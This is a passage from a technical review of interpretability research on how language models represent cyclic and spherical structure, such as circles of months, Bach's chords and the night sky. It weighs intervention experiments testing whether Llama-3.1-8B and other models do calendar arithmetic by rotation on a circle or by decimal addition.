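Storan and colleagues extend the theory from cycles to other symmetry groups. If word co-occurrence stays the same under every transformation in a group, the words' coordinates are entries of the group's irreducible representations, the same matrices that appeared in networks trained on permutations. For months, these entries are sines and cosines.

They also test a more complicated group, using the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach. Transposition moves every note up by the same amount, and inversion turns a chord upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Together they form a group of 24 transformations, and the order in which they are applied matters. If the group's symmetry were exact, 19 numbers would determine the whole table of chord co-occurrences, which otherwise has 300 independent entries. Those 19 numbers explained 82% of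 the table's variation. Another well-known group from music theory also leaves 19 numbers free but explained only 44%, so the number of adjustable values alone does not account for the good fit.

The strongest wave for the chords turns by 150 degrees for each semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns the wave by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart therefore become neighbours, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The theory allows several other orders, and the frequencies in Bach's music determine which wave is strongest. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98 in this plane and 0.80 in the third-strongest plane.

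Storan and colleagues also made predictions for held-out chorales. When they assumed the symmetry, 12 chorales were enough to reach an average similarity of 0.89, while the unrestricted table needed about 50. This is stronger evidence for the symmetry than a fit to the same data, because a false symmetry would make predictions for new music worse.

### Correcting the celestial sphere

A known regularity can be used to correct an explanation of how models represent the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then used linear regression to predict each object's position on a unit sphere from the strongest components of the model's activity, leaving that object out of the fit. This worked well in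 six of the models, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. After further tests ruled out a flat star chart and a map that includes the distances to the stars, they concluded that the models represent the sky as a sphere.

The theory instead predicts that if the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the components should be spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and a plain sphere would have only these. The theory also predicts five harmonics of degree 2, seven of degree 3 and so on, which vary faster across the sky.

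A simple example shows the difference. Let the similarity at angle $\theta$ be $\cos\theta$ for a plain sphere, and add half of the degree-2 term, $(3\cos^2\theta - 1)/2$, for the alternative:

| Angle between objects | Similarity, degree 1 only | Similarity, degrees 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | −0.5 |

The squared distance between two points is twice the drop in similarity from its value at 0°. On the plain sphere, it doubles from 2 to 4 as the angle increases from 90° to 180°. With degree 2 included, it rises only from 3.5 to 4. The smaller rise suits text better, since someone writing a guide to the stars mentions neighbouring objects together but has little reason to treat objects 90° apart differently from objects on opposite sides of the sky.

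Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activity that Berdnikov and Liokumovich published. In five of the seven models, the components followed roughly the predicted order, with the strongest mostly of degree 1 and the next ones mostly of higher degree. For Mistral Large 2, the average similarity to the predicted positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they assigned the objects to random positions. Mixtral was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b, where the original analysis had also failed, showed no clear order.

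Both teams used the known positions of the stars. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether a linear fit could recover them, but such a fit finds the degree-1 part whether or not anything else is there. Storan and colleagues worked out what all the components should look like, which revealed the part that the sphere left out. The strongest components form a sphere, and the full set of points lies on a closed surface like a sphere, bent through at least eight dimensions instead of three. Storan and colleagues' statement that the representation is not a sphere is therefore a little too strong.

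### How much of this comes from the text?

The harmonics in the language models are weaker evidence about text than the months are. Nobody has the counts from the models' training data, so Storan and colleagues started from the similarities in the models' own activity. If these similarities depend only on angle, harmonics follow by algebra, whatever caused the dependence. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) uses the same argument for numbers and states that it assumes the similarities are symmetric, without proving that the data or the task makes them so. In the sky models, the dependence was also only partial, with angle alone explaining 40% to 58% of the variation in similarity in the five successful models.

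To connect the pattern with text, Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also appeared together in the text. Embeddings from these books matched the degree-1 prediction with an average similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for random positions. This result is favoured by the choice of books, which selects for much the same pattern. For degree 2, which the rule for choosing books does not directly select for, the match was 0.39 against 0.27, only just outside the range expected by chance. In simulations, books with the same underlying pattern would need 32 to 64 times as much text to match Mistral's 0.92. A large model may well have been trained on that much text, but its training data probably also included tables of celestial coordinates, which could produce the same geometry.

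The mathematical proof has a similar gap, because it applies to word embeddings, where each word has one fixed position, while a language model's activity changes with the prompt. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general prompts such as "X was first observed by", the sky pattern almost vanished from the strongest components. In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) come closer to real language models. They prove that if next-word probabilities have a cyclic symmetry, for example when each successive weekday in a question shifts the likely answers by one day, the best possible last layer has that symmetry too. Their proof treats the activity entering this layer as freely adjustable, so it leaves out the rest of the network. They also found approximately the predicted pattern in open models.

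A missing circle does not necessarily mean the analysis has failed, either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. Autoencoders with fewer than six internal dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten placed the features in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own direction. The data had the same symmetry throughout. When the researchers compressed 10,000 words from Wikipedia into 1,000 dimensions, the months did form a circle, so having too few dimensions may partly explain why language models have one.

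Even a perfect match with the text would show only what a model represents. Word embeddings contain the circle of months although they do no calendar arithmetic, so the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b had hardly any trace of the sphere in the sky results, yet it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree when asked directly for coordinates. Finding out whether a model uses its circle requires causal interventions.

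## Does the language model compute with the circle?

The circle of months alone does not support the claim that a language model calculates with it, because the statistics of text are enough to produce the circle, as Karkada and colleagues showed. On this account, the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by starting at August, which lies at 240 degrees, and moving half a turn to February. Small networks trained on modular addition calculate in roughly this way, and the account has the right period of twelve.

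A person might instead count August as month 8, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12. Both methods give February, but they differ in ways that researchers can test:

| | Rotation | Addition, then conversion |
|---|---|---|
| State after combining August and six | 60 degrees on the circle of months | The number 14 |
| Sums of 3 and 15, which both mean March | Same state | Different states |
| Questions that run past December | No harder than others | Harder, because of the extra step |

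### The first interventions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find circles of weekdays and months in language models. Each autoencoder feature is a single direction, but a circle spans two dimensions, so an autoencoder tends to describe a circle with several features that point to different places around it. They therefore grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the model's activity from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. They also found circles of weekdays and months in the larger Mistral 7B.

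GPT-2 could not do calendar arithmetic despite its circles. It answered 8 of 49 questions about weekdays and 10 of 144 about months, which is about as good as guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. On these two models, Engels and colleagues tested the circles by intervention:

1. They took the five strongest components of the activity at the word for the starting month and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with month $\alpha$ at $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/12,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/12)$.
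2. They moved the point for one month, such as August, to the ideal point for another, such as October. They set the rest of the activity at that word to its average over all the prompts.
3. They let the model continue and measured how far it now favoured the answer for October.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the activity at that word with activity from a prompt about October. In Mistral, the researchers also moved the point for a weekday to places inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

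This is good evidence that the model reads the starting month or day from the circle, but the experiment does not show what the model does next. If August is changed to October and the question asks for the month six months later, the model will answer "April" whether it rotates by half a turn or adds 10 and 6 and converts 16 to a month. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral, after subtracting everything that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately. They suggested that the model might use something like the clock or pizza algorithm, but did not test this.

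### Swapping one variable between two prompts

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model questions about months, weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". Their main method, distributed alignment search, finds the part of the model's activity that carries one variable, such as the starting month.

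If a researcher copies only the starting month from the prompt "six months after October" into the prompt "two months after April", the model should answer "December", two months after October. Copying only the number of months should give "October", and copying the first prompt's answer should give "April".

Let $h_c$ be the activity for the first prompt and $h_o$ the activity for the second, at the same layer and position. The swap replaces $h_o$ with

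$$h = h_o + R(R^{\mathsf T}h_c - R^{\mathsf T}h_o),$$

where the columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions. This changes the activity along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $R$, but not the language model, until swaps produce the expected answers. Feucht and colleagues used up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096 dimensions.

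They worked at the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The best results came from layer 18 of 32, on either side of its MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. These are the success rates on 512 held-out pairs of prompts:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
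| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points immediately after the MLP. By then the model has evidently begun to combine the month with the number of months, so neither is available separately. The months task has only 288 prompts, so the held-out pairs are new combinations of largely the same prompts. They show that the method did not memorise pairs, but not that it would work on differently worded questions.

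If the model rotated along the circle of months, the answer's circle should appear where the inputs come together. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find it at the final position until layers 22 to 25. By itself, this is weak evidence against rotation, because they searched only the five strongest components of the activity. Engels and colleagues had to subtract the effects of the inputs to see the answer's circle in Mistral, and those effects could also be hiding a circle at layer 18 here.

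### Fourteen, then February

Swaps between different tasks provide much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer part of the activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. If the model had already worked out "February", the swap should have made it output a month, or at best the number 2. Instead, the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August). Across the months questions, it output the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The swap never made the model output a month.

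Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer "March", but after the swap they led to different numbers. A circle with a period of twelve puts both sums at the same point, so it cannot preserve this difference. The model therefore had information at layer 18 that rotation along the circle of months would have discarded.

The reverse swap also worked. Copying the activity for "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy on sums of the same size. $R$ was never trained on swaps between tasks, so this success is harder to attribute to a flexible search.

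The model's mistakes fit the same account. It answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68% when the sum was 13 to 24 and 31% when it was 25 to 36. When it answered incorrectly, swapping the activity into an addition prompt still revealed the right sum in 63% of interventions. For "twenty months after October", the model could calculate 30 but fail to turn it into June. Some of the decline may be because large numbers of months are rarer in text, but rotation doesn't explain why "four months after November" should be harder than "four months after January".

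### Circles with the wrong period

Llama-3.1-8B uses circles for this sum, but their periods come from the decimal system. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to recover $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$, where $n$ is the sum and $T$ is a period. The clearest periods were 2, 5, 10 and 20, with weaker evidence for 50 and 100. At layer 18, the same probes also found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 on questions about months, weekdays and hours.

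This is how 8 + 6 looks on four of these circles, and on a circle of months for comparison:

| Period | 8 (August) | 6 | Sum, 14 | 2 (February) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 36° |
| 12 | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° |

On every circle, the angles of 8 and 6 add up to the angle of 14, ignoring full turns. The circle of months gives 14 and 2 the same angle, but the circles with periods of 5, 10 and 20 give them different angles. On the circle with period 2, they have the same angle only because both are even. A researcher who expected a period of 12 because the calendar has one would look for the wrong regularity.

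To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues changed the model's activity on each question so that its angles matched a different sum. On average, this moved the answer to the intended month, day or hour. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the intervention largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers must also use something that the intervention did not change.

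The neurons are more convincing. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output lies largely within the directions that carry the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Sixteen of them met the same criterion for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. The table gives the model's accuracy after interventions on this MLP, with all other layers working normally and with amounts of at most one full cycle for the first three tasks:

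| Task | Intact | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Switching off just two of the neurons, which respond to whether the sum is odd or even, moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

Without the 28 neurons, the model's accuracy stayed well above guessing, so it has other ways to get the answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is common in language models because several mechanisms run in parallel, and more than one combination may be enough for a task. Rotation could in principle be one of these other ways. But the remaining 37% accuracy on months is not evidence of rotation, because accuracy on ordinary addition, which has no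 calendar circle, also stayed far above guessing.

The results for weekdays are less tidy, because weekdays have no agreed numbering. Swaps into addition prompts made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while the interventions on the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose these numberings after seeing the results, which they acknowledge are messy. The neuron experiment does not depend on any numbering, so it is better evidence that weekday questions use the shared addition mechanism.

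### Seven points instead of a ring

Even if the circle only stores the starting day, it could represent time continuously, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activity slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the circle is continuous in Llama-3.1-8B and partly in two other models.

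They averaged the activity for each weekday, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages, and moved the activity along the curve in equal steps at layer 2. A step changed the later activity and the output a lot between weekdays, but hardly at all near a weekday. At layer 28, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the curve between weekdays as at them. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral 7B and 1.3 for GPT-2 XL. In Llama and Mistral, the stable regions also extend inwards and outwards from each weekday, like the spokes of a wheel.

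If the ring represented time continuously, each hour would take up about 2 degrees, so 1 am and 11 pm should each lie more than 20 degrees from noon, on opposite sides. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", using 22 different hours. The time moved the activity by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

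They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If position on the ring sets the predicted time, moving the activity for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day should change the prediction by about 12 hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activity the same distance in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and moving it the opposite way made it 1.8 hours earlier. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the ring.

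The space between days did not represent uncertainty either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday", the activity stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the choice between them became more even. In ordinary web text, the activity for each weekday varied widely with context, but context mostly shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

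These results are evidence against a continuous ring, but not against rotation in whole days. A heptagon fits onto itself when it turns by one seventh of a circle, and the small networks that add on circles only receive whole numbers. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate points, since there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues accept that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently, and that low sensitivity may not always identify a natural state of the model.

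### Smooth steering near the output

The best remaining evidence that the shape of the circle matters comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. At layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the activity for all questions with the same answer and fitted a curve through the averages. Moving the activity along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the output's probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line between the same two points made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also correlated with distances between the model's output probabilities, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

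However, layer 28 comes ten layers after the model combines its inputs and only a few layers before the output. At that depth, a small change in activity translates fairly directly into a small change in the probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but moved the activity for the starting day at layer 2, the output changed in steps. The late circle therefore seems to represent the model's finished answer. It affects the output, but its smoothness gives little evidence of how the model found the answer.

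Work on a different model suggests the same conclusion. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) fitted linear operations that advance the weekday by one, two or three days in SmolLM3-3B. Interventions before layer 22 of 36 did not change the answer, so the role of the earlier layers remains unclear. Interventions in later layers could change the answer in a way that followed the weekly cycle, but the paper describes its operations as "a partially causal linear summary, not the model's own mechanism".

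### Can circuits exchange their circles?

If circles were a common format for calculation, a circuit for weekdays might work in place of a circuit for months. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with seven tasks, including months, musical notes and the files of a chessboard. For each task, they found a small set of MLP neurons at one layer that could largely preserve the right answer with the rest of that MLP switched off. They then tested these sets across tasks. For example, they switched off the weekday neurons during a question about months and filled in those neurons' activity from a weekday question. A score of 0 means that the filled-in activity repaired none of the damage, and 1 means that it repaired all of it.

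The repair depended on the step. Activity from a question with the same step, such as two places forward, scored 0.65 higher on average than activity from the same task with a different step (95% interval 0.47 to 0.84). Both kinds of activity came from tasks with clear circles, so a circular shape alone was not enough for the repair. Desai and Pendharkar also described each circuit as a movement in its circular plane, but the similarity of two movements was almost unrelated to how well the circuits could exchange activity (correlation 0.03).

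This does not distinguish rotation from addition, because both methods require the distance to move. The neuron sets also overlapped much less than those of Feucht and colleagues. In the median comparison, the two sets shared only 12% of their combined neurons. The difference may come from the model, or from the search, which can pick different neurons among those that do similar work. The circuits are also somewhat uncertain, since only three of the seven still met the original standard on new prompts. Llama-3.1-8B had too few valid comparisons to tell whether it behaves differently.

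### What would restore the rotation account

The evidence against rotation is strong for one model and one kind of question. Engels and colleagues used different prompts and studied Mistral 7B and an earlier version of Llama. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that their mechanism exists in other models. They also did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", or explain how the model turns 14 into February. The circle of months might help with that step, since 14 falls at February on a circle with a period of twelve.

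More evidence that a circle carries useful information would not show that the model computes with the circle. In *Shape Happens*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) added noise to the parts of the activity that hold dates and times. In the main example, accuracy fell from 81% to 45%, while noise in random parts changed it by about half a point. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar result for a helix in Llama-3.1-8B that represents how many characters a line contains. Removing the helix's three main components greatly increased errors about where to break the line, while removing three random ones had little or no effect. In both cases the model needs the information, but any method of calculation would do worse without its inputs.

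To support rotation, researchers would need to find a component with a period of 12 for months and 7 for weekdays in the layer where the model combines the inputs. Removing it should damage calendar questions but leave ordinary addition intact. Turning the month component by 30 degrees, while the decimal circles stay unchanged, should advance the answer by one month, including from December to January. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 should also become interchangeable at that layer. Mistral 7B would be a good model to test, because its late circle of answers prompted the original suggestion of a clock or pizza algorithm.
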